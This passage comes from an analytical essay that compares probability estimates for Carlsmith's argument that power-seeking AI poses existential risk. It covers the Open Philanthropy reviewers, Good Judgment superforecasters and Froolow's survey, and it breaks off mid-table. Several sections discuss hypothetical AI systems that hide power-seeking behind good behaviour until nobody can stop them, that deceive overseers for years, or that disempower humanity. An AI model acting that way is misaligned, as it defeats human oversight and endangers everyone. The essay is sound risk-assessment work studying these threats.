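Eight reviewers other than Thorstad gave all six numbers. The share-of-the-spread formula divides the variation in their log totals among the premises. The first column of figures below gives the result for those eight, and the second includes Thorstad.

| Premise | Eight reviewers | Eight reviewers plus Thorstad |
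|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 20% | 1% |
| Incentives | 2% | 9% |
| Alignment difficulty | 25% | 48% |
| High-impact failures | 17% | 6% |
| Disempowerment | 25% | 36% |
| Catastrophe | 11% | 0% |

Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment tie as the most influential steps among the eight reviewers, as they did when Carlsmith's own credences were the only input. The bridging premises together account for 53 percent of the spread and the upstream premises for 47 percent. Incentives explains almost none of it, because the reviewers who doubted that step most, Nanda and Anonymous 1, had totals near the middle.

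With only eight reviewers, removing one can change the shares substantially. Without Garfinkel, the share of Alignment difficulty falls from 25 to 12 percent, because his 15 percent estimate for that step is much lower than anyone else's. Without Anonymous 1, the share of High-impact failures falls from 17 to 11 percent. Disempowerment is steadier, staying between 18 and 28 percent whichever reviewer is removed. Adding Wallace, with his missing Catastrophe estimate set to 100 percent, raises the share of Timelines from 20 to 27 percent, narrowly the largest.

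Including Thorstad changes the results much more. His total is about 18,000 times smaller than the next lowest, Garfinkel's, and adding it makes the variance of the log totals more than six times larger. The results then mostly reflect how he differs from the other reviewers. He gave very low estimates for Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment, so those two premises account for 84 percent of the spread. Timelines contributes almost nothing, because his estimate for it is above average even though his total is the lowest.

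Leaving Thorstad out doesn't mean his numbers are wrong. On a log scale, he is further from Garfinkel than Garfinkel is from Kokotajlo. But for somebody deciding how much effort to spend on the problem, it is more accurate to treat Garfinkel as closer to Thorstad, since both think this catastrophe is very unlikely and Kokotajlo thinks it is likely.

### Is power-seeking a natural failure?

Garfinkel told Open Philanthropy that Alignment difficulty seemed to be his most important disagreement with Carlsmith. His answers to its *Alignment report reviewer questions* concentrate on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with many different objectives would all have reason to seek power, because power helps with almost anything. He does think that the best plan for the vast majority of possible objectives would involve gaining power in harmful ways. But he doubts that this is true of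 the objectives that training produces, because developers don't pick objectives at random.

He gives the example of a toy car that can switch its engine on or leave it off. Switching it on makes a huge number of trips possible, while leaving it off allows only one outcome, so nearly every objective would favour switching it on. Yet penalising the car each time it switched the engine on would soon train it to stay still. Letting the car adjust its speed in much finer steps would enormously increase the number of possible trips without making the training any harder.

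Garfinkel also doubts that human evolution is a good guide to how AI systems will behave. People seek power, but their ancestors often gained from violence, whereas developers would almost never reward an AI system for it. He notes that trying to build planes naturally produces some that crash, but no sensible method of making trousers produces trousers that explode. He considers it an open question where an AI system that kills everyone falls between those two examples.

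Carlsmith found the trousers comparison useful, but replied that he worried mainly about good behaviour that comes from bad reasoning, rather than trainers rewarding behaviour that looks bad. A system built to do science might come to want to learn as much as possible, see that harming people now would get it caught, and behave perfectly until nobody could stop it. Training would then reward the scheming along with the behaviour. Garfinkel agreed that a system that plans is more dangerous than one that only repeats what worked before, because its overseers may not see the plans, but was unsure how much more. His 15 percent looks reasonable if planning makes little difference, while the 75 percent that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave is easier to defend if planning usually turns a slightly wrong objective into hidden power-seeking.

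Thorstad also wanted a fuller positive argument for instrumental convergence. In 2026, he argued that the case for AI catastrophe needs a strong version of that claim, and that none of the leading defences establishes that version. His doubt overlaps with Garfinkel's, but his 0.1 percent for Alignment difficulty is 150 times lower than Garfinkel's estimate. Failing to find a good argument for a claim is a reason to lower its probability, but getting down to 1 in 1,000 also requires positive reasons to think the claim false, or a general rule that such claims start out extremely improbable.

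Wallace's 30 percent for Alignment difficulty has a different basis. He suspects that understanding an APS system's goals is closely connected with knowing how to build one, so people who can build such a system will probably understand its goals. He also doubts that anyone will teach these systems their goals by a method as crude as feeding them training data. His high bridging numbers fit this view, although he may not have reasoned this way. If understanding normally comes with the ability to build, then in a world where alignment is still hard, people have built something they badly misunderstand and have poor prospects of controlling it.

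### Can people contain misaligned systems?

Aschenbrenner's disagreement with Carlsmith begins at a later step, Disempowerment. He accepted Carlsmith's numbers for Incentives, Alignment difficulty and High-impact failures, and agreed that AI systems might well do damage on the scale of climate change. But he gave Disempowerment only 20 percent because he expected people to stop the systems after such damage.

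Aschenbrenner's main reason is competition. He sees human society as a collection of badly behaved agents that hold one another in check. He considers China very misaligned and probably power-seeking, yet it has not taken over the world, despite having the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the second-largest military. Amazon has enormous power and doesn't share all of society's aims, but laws and markets more or less keep it useful. A misaligned AI would likewise face rivals, including many specialised AI systems that defend computer networks. If it began to seize power, the US Navy could also stop shipments of chips, and missiles could destroy its data centres.

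He adds that governments are often too cautious about new technology. They suspended a Covid-19 vaccine because of extremely rare side effects while the virus was spreading, and in 2020 no country ran trials that deliberately infected volunteers, though these might have made vaccines available months earlier. He would expect similar caution, and extraordinary measures if needed, once AI systems began to do serious harm.

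Aschenbrenner names two ways this could fail. A single system might become vastly more capable than everything around it almost overnight, which AI researchers call "foom". Or many systems might deceive people in the same way for years, until militaries everywhere depended on them. He finds the second scenario implausible because so many separate systems would have to keep up the deception through testing and use, and because rival countries are unlikely to hand their armed forces to the same AI.

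Carlsmith replies that competition between AI systems protects humanity only if humans and the tools they control remain among the serious competitors. He asks readers to imagine a world run by powerful AI systems, each trying to get the most clicks for a different website. The systems are evenly matched, so none of them can take over, but people can no longer compete with any of them. One way for people to stay competitive is to build aligned APS systems that can match the misaligned ones. Without them, people would have to rely on other advantages, such as better cybersecurity or control over chips, and Carlsmith thinks those would mostly give them more time.

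He also questions whether the systems' failures would be independent. Different companies would be building APS systems at the same time, and if nobody had worked out how to align them, the systems would all be misaligned for the same reason, without conspiring. Using one misaligned system to fight another would mean giving the defender more power so that it could win, and controlling it well enough to trust it, which is much the same as the original problem. Chip controls would be less effective once developers had finished training a system, since running it takes much less computing power than training it.

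This exchange partly explains the gap between 20 and 40 percent. Aschenbrenner reasons from the history of misaligned humans and institutions, which others with comparable abilities have usually resisted. Carlsmith doubts that this history applies once the most powerful actors are no longer human. The China example supports Aschenbrenner only if the gap in ability between AI systems and people stays within what armies, laws and markets have handled before.

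### Are there warning shots?

Kokotajlo gave Disempowerment 95 percent, the highest figure in the table. He thinks much of the optimism about AI depends on warning shots or comes with an expectation of them, and he sees many ways suitable warnings might not come. He also expects civilisation to respond badly to the warnings it gets. These doubts affect two premises, so their combined effect is larger than any one column shows. Poor warnings make a trillion dollars of damage more likely, and a poor response makes that damage more likely to be followed by disempowerment.

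Soares is more pessimistic than any other reviewer. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agrees with Carlsmith that the chance of catastrophe by 2070 is at least 5 percent, but says it is much higher. One reason is that he thinks a warning shot is possible only within a narrow range of abilities, where an AI system is strong enough to do enormous damage but too weak to take over. Developers might pass through this range quickly or skip it. On that view, High-impact failures and Disempowerment are hardly separate steps, because a system that can do a trillion dollars of damage can probably also take over.

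Carlsmith raised a similar point against Aschenbrenner, who had imagined a frightening failure followed by a worldwide halt to APS development. An attempt to take power would lead to a halt only if it failed and also scared governments into stopping a hugely profitable industry. But Carlsmith expects smaller warnings first, and his 40 percent estimate for Disempowerment falls between the estimates of people who expect useful warnings and those who expect none.

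Several reviewers fall in between for other reasons. Levinstein, at 50 percent, wanted more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI systems, and to human advantages other than intelligence. He also raised the possibility that people would hand over power voluntarily. Thorstad, at 0.5 percent, doubts that disempowerment would be permanent, though his view allows for enormous damage and even a temporary loss of control.

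### When is a takeover not a catastrophe?

Six of the nine reviewers who estimated all six premises put Catastrophe at 80 percent or higher. Aschenbrenner, the most important exception, put it at 50 percent. He argues that if people would fight hard against an obviously malevolent AI, and would probably win, then the systems that do take over are mostly ones that people didn't mind very much. He imagines an AI that maximises economic output and understands what that means, but neglects opera. He thinks losing power to it would be more like seeing a party you dislike win an election than like a Nazi conquest. He also thinks an AI could have better values than people do. Evolution is a crude process, yet it produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, and he sees no reason to rule out the same for AI.

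Carlsmith rejects the first argument because he thinks that, in most worlds where the other five premises hold, people wanted to stop the takeover but couldn't. He rejects the second because he expects an AI trained to get clicks to keep caring about clicks, however well it understands morality.

Aschenbrenner's numbers may also count some of his doubt twice. He said that his 20 percent for Disempowerment mostly covered catastrophic takeovers and left out subtle ones. If that number already excludes harmless takeovers, halving the total for Catastrophe discounts for them a second time. With Catastrophe set to 100 percent, his total would be 1 percent instead of 0.5 percent. Some of the halving would still be justified, because his point about better values applies to any AI.

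Garfinkel, who estimates 75 percent, describes an AI that behaves like a benign dictator, caring about human welfare and inequality but refusing to let anyone shut it down. He also suggests that people might treat AI systems terribly, in which case an accidental loss of human power could be morally better than no loss. Carlsmith answered that he wouldn't count the situation as disempowerment if people could still direct large amounts of resources as they liked. Tarsney's estimate of 80 percent reflects a related possibility, that humanity ought to have given the AI systems power but failed to.

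### Why High-impact failures and Disempowerment belong together

People who agree about how likely humanity is to correct its mistakes can still put that optimism at different steps. Compare three reviewers:

| Reviewer | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous 1 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 20% |

Anonymous 1 expects warning shots and corrective feedback to work before the damage reaches a trillion dollars, and has little hope of correction after that. Aschenbrenner expects the damage to happen and people to act afterward. Tarsney splits the chance of correction almost evenly between the two steps, High-impact failures and Disempowerment. Anonymous 1's estimate for High-impact failures is less than a sixth of Aschenbrenner's, but the estimate for Disempowerment is more than four times Aschenbrenner's.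 When the two estimates are multiplied, the reviewers' results are close.

Garfinkel told Open Philanthropy that he found the two premises hard to judge separately and would rather skip the first. A trillion dollars of damage could mean a financial crash, an accidental pandemic, political unrest or the collapse of a valuable company, and these would imply very different levels of danger from the AI systems. Carlsmith agreed that the threshold was ambiguous. He added that AI systems might outgrow human institutions without damaging anything, for instance by building their own economy, and that case would not satisfy the High-impact failures premise even if humanity ended up with no power.

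Treating the pair as one step makes the results more stable. The pair accounts for 42 percent of the spread among the eight reviewers and 43 percent when Thorstad is added, while the share of one premise falls from 17 to 6 percent and the share of the other rises from 25 to 36 percent. The pair is by far the largest source of disagreement among the eight, but with Thorstad it comes second to Alignment difficulty, which accounts for 48 percent.

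### Granting Timelines and Incentives

The Timelines and Incentives premises are harder to doubt now than when most of these people answered. The next table sets both to 100 percent for everyone who gave separate numbers for the later steps and leaves the other answers unchanged.

| Reviewer | High-impact failures and Disempowerment together | Implied total | Implied total with Timelines and Incentives granted |
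|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 86% | 44% | 63% |
| Lifland | 72% | 30% | 51% |
| Nanda | 40% | 9% | 28% |
| Levinstein | 40% | 11% | 23% |
| Wallace (Catastrophe at 100%) | 71% | 1.7% | 21% |
| Carlsmith (April 2021) | 26% | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| Tarsney | 20% | 3.5% | 8% |
| Anonymous 1 | 9% | 2.3% | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 13% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Garfinkel | 15% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Thorstad | 0.15% | 0.00002% | 0.0001% |

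Wallace's estimate changes the most in this table. It starts at a third of Carlsmith's implied total and ends at more than twice Carlsmith's. It starts low almost entirely because he forecasts slow progress.

Garfinkel and Kokotajlo remain far apart after the early premises are settled. Kokotajlo's implied total was about 108 times Garfinkel's before the change and is still 37 times as large afterwards. In doublings, the gap shrinks only from 6.7 to 5.2. Alignment difficulty accounts for 2.3 of the remaining doublings, Disempowerment for 1.7, High-impact failures for 0.8 and Catastrophe for 0.4. In percentage points, the gap widens from about 43 to about 61, because settling the early premises raises a high estimate by more points than a low one.

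The same thing happens across the eight reviewers who gave all six numbers, leaving Thorstad out. If Timelines and Incentives are taken as given, Alignment difficulty accounts for 31 percent of the remaining spread, High-impact failures for 26 percent, Disempowerment for 29 percent and Catastrophe for 14 percent. The steps after misalignment account for 69 percent, up from 53 percent. Rapid progress in AI has removed one source of disagreement, and the reviewers now differ mainly over whether people can control misaligned systems and how hard such systems are to avoid.

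The reviewers might also have changed their estimates for the later steps. Aschenbrenner was optimistic partly because he expected APS systems to arrive well after other very capable AI, giving people time to gain experience and build alignment tools. If APS systems came soon, he would have less reason to be confident about Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment. Had he learned in 2021 that they were close, his estimate would probably have been higher than 2.6 percent.

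### How much weight the numbers can bear

The spread partly reflects the choice of reviewers. Open Philanthropy sought out people with strong disagreements, so the extremes are probably farther apart than they would be in a random group of equally well-informed people. Percentages calculated from eight answers can show where these reviewers differ, but not how experts in general differ.

The reviewers' agreement is also suspect because they read Carlsmith's report, including his numbers, before giving their own. Four of them gave exactly his 80 percent for Incentives, and Lifland and Nanda matched his 65 percent for Timelines. Aschenbrenner wrote that he would accept Carlsmith's figures for two other premises. If reviewers tended to stay near Carlsmith's number when they had no strong view, the premises they thought about least would look the least controversial. That may help explain why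 Incentives accounts for only 2 percent of the spread.

Soares gave the highest total, but the calculation can't include him because he combined the steps it is meant to separate. If he had estimated them separately, his numbers would probably have strengthened the contrast between reviewers who trust people to correct mistakes and those who don't.

Some reviewers' overall views differ from the product of their six numbers. Kokotajlo's numbers multiply to 44 percent, but he stated 65 percent, partly because he distrusts estimates built from many steps. Lifland gave 30 percent for Carlsmith's argument and 35 to 40 percent for any existential catastrophe caused by AI. Garfinkel's product was 0.4 percent, and he said afterwards that he was a little surprised it was so small, since he would have guessed a couple of percent.

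Kokotajlo has since moved his median date slightly, from 2030 for APS systems in his review to 2029, given in September 2025, for AGI, a related but different milestone. He had already put the Timelines step at 77 percent, so raising it to 100 percent would increase his implied total only from 44 to 57 percent.

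## Why do superforecasters end near 1 percent?

Good Judgment chose its superforecasters for their forecasting record, not for their opinions about AI. They gave Carlsmith's whole argument a probability of 1 percent, compared with his 5 percent. They gave higher probabilities than he did to every step up to and including misalignment, and much lower probabilities to every step after it.

### Two rounds of answers

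In September 2022, Good Judgment collected answers from 21 superforecasters who had worked alone. It classed ten as AI experts and eleven as non-experts, and 17 allowed it to publish their written reviews. The superforecasters filled in nearly the same questionnaire as Open Philanthropy's reviewers, with one added question about whether splitting the argument into steps biases the overall estimate.

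Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could work as a team, challenge one another and revise their answers. Other superforecasters joined at this stage. In May 2023, Good Judgment reopened the questions for a last round of updates and took the median of everyone's latest forecast. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, paid for the project, as he notes in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

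| | Carlsmith (April 2021) | Superforecasters alone (September 2022) | Superforecasters, final (May 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Upstream product | 21% | 29% | 42% |
| Bridging product | 25% | 3.1% | 0.5% |
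| Implied total | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters' figures are medians, and the products multiply those medians. Between the two rounds, the group's median moved further from Carlsmith's number on all six premises. It rose on the three upstream premises, where it was already higher, and fell on the three bridging premises, where it was already lower. Discussion may have caused this, but the newcomers may also have held different views from the original 21.

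The superforecasters rated Alignment difficulty higher than Carlsmith did, although their total was a fifth of his. An automated summary posted under his article reported the reverse, and Paul Christiano corrected it in the comments. The mistake is easy to make because a lower total might suggest more confidence in alignment.

### Where they part from Carlsmith

The next table follows 1,000 imaginary futures through the six premises, using Carlsmith's credences and then the superforecasters' final medians.

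| Futures left after | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 650 | 800 |
| Incentives | 520 | 720 |
| Alignment difficulty | 208 | 418 |
| High-impact failures | 135 | 104 |
| Disempowerment | 54 | 5 |
| Catastrophe | 51 | 2 |

After the Alignment difficulty step, the superforecasters' probability of a dangerous future is twice Carlsmith's. After the next step, both give roughly a one in eight or one in ten chance that misaligned AI systems will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. So the superforecasters do think serious harm is possible, but they expect people to recover from it in about 95 percent of cases, while Carlsmith expects recovery in 60 percent.

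The superforecasters' medians are lower than Carlsmith's credences by a factor of 2.6 for High-impact failures, 8 for Disempowerment and 2.4 for Catastrophe, so their bridging product is 49 times lower. The product of their upstream numbers is twice his, which makes their implied total 25 times lower than his. The gap between the bridging products is 5.6 doublings, of which Disempowerment accounts for 3.0, High-impact failures for 1.4 and Catastrophe for 1.2.

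If the superforecasters adopted Carlsmith's number for Disempowerment and kept their other answers, their implied total would rise from 0.2 to 1.7 percent. Adopting only his number for High-impact failures, or only his number for Catastrophe, would raise it to about 0.5 percent. If they adopted all three, their total would be 10 percent, twice Carlsmith's own total.

Some of the disagreement over High-impact failures may come from where each side counted its trust in cautious companies. Carlsmith counted some of his under Alignment difficulty. If the superforecasters counted theirs under High-impact failures, one step later, their number would be higher than his for Alignment difficulty and lower for High-impact failures, even if they agreed with him completely about companies. This could explain only part of the difference, since the two steps multiply to 26 percent for Carlsmith and 14.5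 percent for the superforecasters. It can't explain the gap on Disempowerment, where the groups are furthest apart.

Recent progress in AI does little to close the gap. With Timelines and Incentives at 100 percent and the other medians unchanged, the superforecasters' implied total rises from 0.2 to 0.3 percent, while Carlsmith's rises from 5 to 10 percent. The superforecasters' total rises so little because they had already mostly accepted those two premises by May 2023.

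### How individual forecasters reach low totals

A median hides the different ways in which forecasters arrived at similar conclusions. These seven answered alone in September 2022.

| Forecaster | Upstream product | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert 6 | 81% | 100% | 20% | 99% | 16% |
| Expert 3 | 38% | 30% | 70% | 98% | 8% |
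| Expert 7 | 61% | 20% | 33% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Non-expert 9 | 45% | 15% | 1% | 75% | 0.05% |
| Expert 6 | 4% | 2% | 50% | 95% | 0.04% |
| Non-expert 3 | 2% | 60% | 1% | 95% | 0.01% |
| Expert 8 | 35% | 0.001% | 1% | 50% | 0.000002% |

Experts 6 and 8 think damage from misaligned AI will almost certainly stop short of a trillion dollars. Expert 8's answer is more surprising because they also gave Alignment difficulty 100 percent. Expert 8 is therefore confident, at odds of 100,000 to 1, that people will keep nearly all misaligned systems out of use or contain the ones they release, for up to several decades. The lowest estimate for this step among Open Philanthropy's reviewers was 10 percent. A good case for corporate caution and useful warning shots could support 10 percent, or perhaps 2, but it is hard to see what evidence could support one in 100,000.

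Non-experts 3 and 9 are confident in recovery. Non-expert 3 thinks it more likely than not that misaligned systems would do a trillion dollars of damage, given the earlier steps, but still gives Disempowerment 1 percent. Aschenbrenner argued for a milder version of this position, predicting that governments would take extraordinary measures against AI systems that had done serious harm. The strict wording of the premise also favours low numbers. If humans won a war against AI systems after ten years, it would not count, and neither would a takeover that left several countries independent.

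*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a similar pattern in a separate study. The sceptics in that study were mostly superforecasters, and the questions that mattered most to them were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI.

Expert 7 is closer to Carlsmith on Disempowerment, at 33 percent, but puts Catastrophe at only 20 percent. Expert 7's upstream product is 61 percent, three times Carlsmith's, but the total is still under 1 percent because modest doubts about several later steps have the same effect as one large doubt. Non-expert 6 and Expert 3 end up above Carlsmith's 5 percent because they are more pessimistic than he is about the upstream steps. Neither has a higher bridging product than his.

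The forecasters whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts were more worried than the others about some steps and less worried about others. Their median for Alignment difficulty was 65 percent, against 40 percent for the non-experts, but their median for High-impact failures was 13.5 percent, against 40. The two groups nearly agreed on Disempowerment, at 13.5 and 15 percent, and differed widely on Catastrophe, at 20 and 96.5 percent. Forecasters who knew more about AI seem to have thought alignment harder but its failure less damaging.

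The share-of-the-spread formula shows which steps separate the superforecasters from one another. It works best for people whose estimates for the steps multiply to roughly their stated total. Twelve of the 21 meet that standard and have a total above 0.01 percent. Experts 1 and 8 also meet it but gave totals of around 0.00001 percent or less, so the second column adds them.

| Premise | Twelve superforecasters | With Experts 1 and 8 |
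|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 25% | 2% |
| Incentives | 4% | −2% |
| Alignment difficulty | 13% | −1% |
| High-impact failures | 30% | 45% |
| Disempowerment | 24% | 32% |
| Catastrophe | 5% | 24% |

Among the twelve, the bridging premises account for 59 percent of the spread, close to the 53 percent among the eight reviewers. High-impact failures and Disempowerment together account for more than half. Adding the two forecasters with tiny totals raises the bridging premises' share to all of the spread, because both gave Carlsmith's upstream premises substantial probabilities but put the probability of what follows close to zero. As with Thorstad, a few extreme answers can determine the result on a log scale, so the first column better shows what divides forecasters of this kind.

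### Do the answers fit together?

Fifteen of the 21 forecasters gave a total within a factor of two of the product of their own six answers, so most of them appear to have understood the method. Some of the others did not, or answered a different question from the one Carlsmith asked.

Expert 4 stated a total of 5 percent, the same as Carlsmith, but Expert 4's six answers multiply to 0.007 percent, 700 times smaller. The answers can't be conditional probabilities that fit the stated total, because the first four already multiply to 2.4 percent, and all six steps can't be more likely than the first four. The last three answers were 7, 5 and 6 percent, which make good sense as overall chances, not conditional on the earlier steps. On that reading, Expert 4 thinks there is a 7 percent chance of enormous damage, and that disempowerment and catastrophe would follow in most of those cases, for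 a total of about 5 percent. Multiplying the answers then counts the doubt about the early steps several times, as in the example of the levee and the hospital.

Expert 9's answers follow the same pattern. They were 40, 15 and 10 percent for the bridging premises, with a stated total of 15 percent, but the product of all six premises is 0.4 percent. Non-expert 10 wrote "20% or around 0%" for the total. The 20 percent matches their answer for Catastrophe, which suggests that forecasters could read the question as asking for the last step alone. Expert 10's mismatch arises because this person gave two sets of answers, for two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged them.

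The question of whether permanent disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe caused the most trouble. Of the 20 forecasters who gave a clear number, nine answered 95 percent or more and seven answered 20 percent or less, with answers ranging from 0.1 to 100 percent. At least some of the low answers more likely come from misreading the question than from a considered view. An answer of 0.1 percent means that permanent disempowerment would be fine in 999 cases out of 1,000, which is hard to defend. Forecasters would give a very low number if they answered for today's world without assuming disempowerment, or if they took "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, since people could lose power and survive. Other low answers may be sincere, because people can honestly disagree about whether a world under AI control would be bad, and some experts may expect the systems to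 treat people well.

The median is fragile because the answers fall into two clusters. In September 2022 nobody gave an answer between 20 and 50 percent, and the median was 76.5 percent only because slightly more forecasters were in the upper cluster. If a few people moved to the lower cluster, or a few newcomers joined it, the median could drop a long way while most people kept their opinions. The final median of 40 percent may therefore be a view that almost nobody holds.

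The group's totals are also inconsistent. Between September 2022 and May 2023, the product of its median estimates for the six steps fell from 0.9 percent to 0.2 percent, while its stated total for the whole argument rose from 0.3 percent to 1 percent. The step estimates therefore implied that the group had become less worried, even though its stated total had more than tripled.

The forecasters' answers to the steps also fit badly with the 6 percent chance they gave to catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, if AGI exists by 2070. Their answers to Carlsmith's premises imply only a 0.3 percent chance of catastrophe if APS systems exist, more than 20 times lower. Dividing their stated total of 1 percent by their 80 percent for Timelines gives 1.25 percent, about a fifth of the 6 percent.

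Part of the difference between the two answers comes from the deadlines, which are 2070 for one question and 2200 for the other. The forecasters gave AGI a 12 percent chance of arriving by 2043, 40 percent by 2070 and 60 percent by 2100. On these numbers, if AGI arrives by 2070, it will probably arrive after 2043. Systems built in 2065 would have only five years before the earlier deadline to do a trillion dollars of damage and disempower humanity. A forecaster who expects takeover to be slow could reasonably think it unlikely by 2070 and several times more likely by 2200. The longer question also counts catastrophes that don't follow a trillion dollars of damage, and AGI may be more dangerous than the least capable APS system. Carlsmith thought the group's 80 percent for APS systems and 40 percent for AGI were compatible in principle, but he left open whether the definitions differ enough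 to justify so large a gap.

The deadline can't explain much of the disagreement with Carlsmith, because he used the same one. He put the chance of APS systems by 2070 at 65 percent, so he had no obvious reason to expect them sooner than the superforecasters did.

### What survives the inconsistencies

The inconsistencies make the size of the gap very uncertain. The factor of 49 between the bridging products comes from multiplying median answers to questions that some people misread. Dividing the stated total of 1 percent by the upstream product of 42 percent instead gives a bridging product of 2.4 percent, only 10 times lower than Carlsmith's. The misreadings mostly lower the estimates, since people who forget that the earlier steps have happened will judge a later step less likely than they should.

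The location of the gap is much more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the medians. Each forecaster's six answers can be split into an upstream product and a bridging product. Of the 20 people who answered all six premises, ten had an upstream product above Carlsmith's 21 percent and ten below. All 20 had a bridging product below his 25 percent, with a median of about 1 percent. In 2022, the typical superforecaster agreed with Carlsmith about the chance of reaching a world with misaligned systems but disagreed about what would happen next.

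The forecasters' bridging products stay below Carlsmith's even if two of them misread the questions. If Expert 4 meant a total of 5 percent, the corresponding bridging product is 15 percent, and for Expert 9 it is 22 percent. These are far higher than the 0.02 and 0.6 percent that their raw answers imply, but still a little lower than Carlsmith's. The result also holds without Catastrophe, the premise with the strangest answers. Leaving it out, Carlsmith's chance that misaligned systems do enormous damage and then disempower humanity is 26 percent. All 21 forecasters, including the one whose other answers were incomplete, were below that, and the highest was at 21 percent.

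Disempowerment is the largest single factor in both rounds, but that ranking is less secure because High-impact failures contributes nearly as much to the difference between the 2022 medians and Carlsmith's numbers. Catastrophe explained little of the gap in 2022 and a factor of 2.4 in 2023, though that increase may mean very little given the two clusters. The safest conclusion is that the superforecasters disagree with Carlsmith about whether people would stop misaligned systems in time, whether they expressed that through High-impact failures or Disempowerment.

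### Should Carlsmith have changed his mind?

When Carlsmith published the results in October 2023, he said he had lowered his estimate somewhat but not heavily. The superforecasters' written arguments hadn't moved him much, and without arguments he found persuasive, he was unsure how far to defer to their numbers on long-range questions, where they have less of a track record. He had also already allowed for many thoughtful people considering AI less dangerous than he does. He compared himself to the domain experts in the separate Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, who still disagreed with superforecasters after debating them.

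Carlsmith accepts that the superforecasters' low estimates should count for something. If higher numbers would have raised his estimate, lower numbers have to reduce it. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10 percent, thinks high and low answers are equally likely, and would move to 14 percent after high ones. Low answers must then take them down to 6 percent, so that the average is still 10. If they had already thought low answers were 70 percent likely, low answers would take them down only to about 8. Carlsmith thinks he would have predicted low numbers, though he never wrote down a forecast. He now treats the result, and the fact that markets and academic economists don't seem to expect AI to cause explosive growth, as reasons to be somewhat more sceptical of his own arguments.

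Carlsmith is also reluctant to defer on Catastrophe, because he considers it largely a question of ethics, on which a good forecasting record is little help. That is a fair reason to set aside the group's 40 percent. But replacing it with Carlsmith's 95 percent raises the group's implied total only from 0.2 to 0.5 percent, so a tenfold difference remains.

Carlsmith's complaint that the written arguments are unpersuasive is weaker than it looks, as he partly concedes. Forecasters and worried researchers mostly know the same considerations but weigh them differently. Successful forecasters may have their greatest advantage in that weighing, and they may not be able to explain it. If so, a reader could find every review unconvincing and still learn something from the estimates. David Mathers, commenting on Carlsmith's article, thought the results deserved more attention because they offer a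 mostly outside check on the people who decide how to spend money on AI risk.

How much to defer to the superforecasters should also vary by step. Their optimism is concentrated on High-impact failures and Disempowerment, and a record of accurate forecasts about governments, armies and companies is more relevant to those steps than to the technical difficulty of alignment. But that record comes from crises in which every side was human. Disempowerment concerns what happens after systems that outperform the best people at strategy or hacking have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and no forecaster has had a question like that resolve.

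## Does uncertainty about each step lower the total?

Carlsmith, his reviewers and the superforecasters each gave a single probability for each premise, though few would claim to be sure of those numbers. Froolow, a health economist, argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) that accounting for this uncertainty makes AI catastrophe much less likely than most worried people think. The paper's best estimate was about 1.6 percent, but it depends on an unusual choice of average. Uncertainty about the steps lowers the risk in a typical case but not the overall probability of catastrophe. If one cause affects several steps, that probability is higher than the result of multiplying the separate averages.

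### Froolow's sampled worlds

Froolow wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at 15 percent if somebody builds AGI. To estimate that chance, Froolow surveyed readers of three websites where people discuss AI risk. Of the 42 who answered, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. Froolow based the questions on Carlsmith's premises but dropped Timelines, because the survey took AGI's existence as given, and added a step to exclude catastrophes that people cause on purpose.

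| Step, assuming AGI exists and the steps above hold | All 42 | 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Alignment difficulty | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Disempowerment | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| Catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |

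Froolow then used the spread of answers as a measure of uncertainty. A computer simulated 5,000 worlds. For each world, it picked a random respondent's answer separately for each of the six questions, then multiplied the six answers to get the risk. The risk was below 1 percent in about a third of the worlds and below 3 percent in about half. But it was above 35 percent in 7.6 percent of the worlds, and 50 percent or more in around 5 percent.

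Low totals are common because one low answer pulls the product down and no high answer can make up for it. Froolow gives the example of four answers of 60 percent followed by one of 10 percent, which multiply to about 1 percent. Even if the sixth answer is 100 percent, the total stays at about 1 percent.

Froolow summarised the 5,000 worlds by taking the geometric mean of their odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The geometric mean of 1 and 100 is 10, because 10 × 10 equals 1 × 100, while their plain average is 50.5. Converting the mean odds back to a probability gave 1.6 percent. The median risk was just under 3 percent, and the plain average was about 9.7 percent.

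Froolow tested the method with only the experts' answers, and with Carlsmith's and his reviewers' numbers adjusted to fit the Future Fund's question. In both tests, 35 to 40 percent of worlds still had a risk below 3 percent. Merging steps that might be redundant removed the lowest totals but hardly changed the geometric mean. The method returned roughly Carlsmith's 5 percent when Froolow used Carlsmith's own numbers with almost no uncertainty around them. These tests support the arithmetic, but they don't settle which average answers the question.

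### Median, mean and the chance of catastrophe

Suppose someone is unsure about the probabilities of two steps, High-impact failures and Disempowerment. For each, they think 10 percent and 70 percent are equally likely to be the right number, and learning the right number for one would not change their estimate for the other. This gives four equally likely cases.

| High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Both happen |
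|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 70% | 7% |
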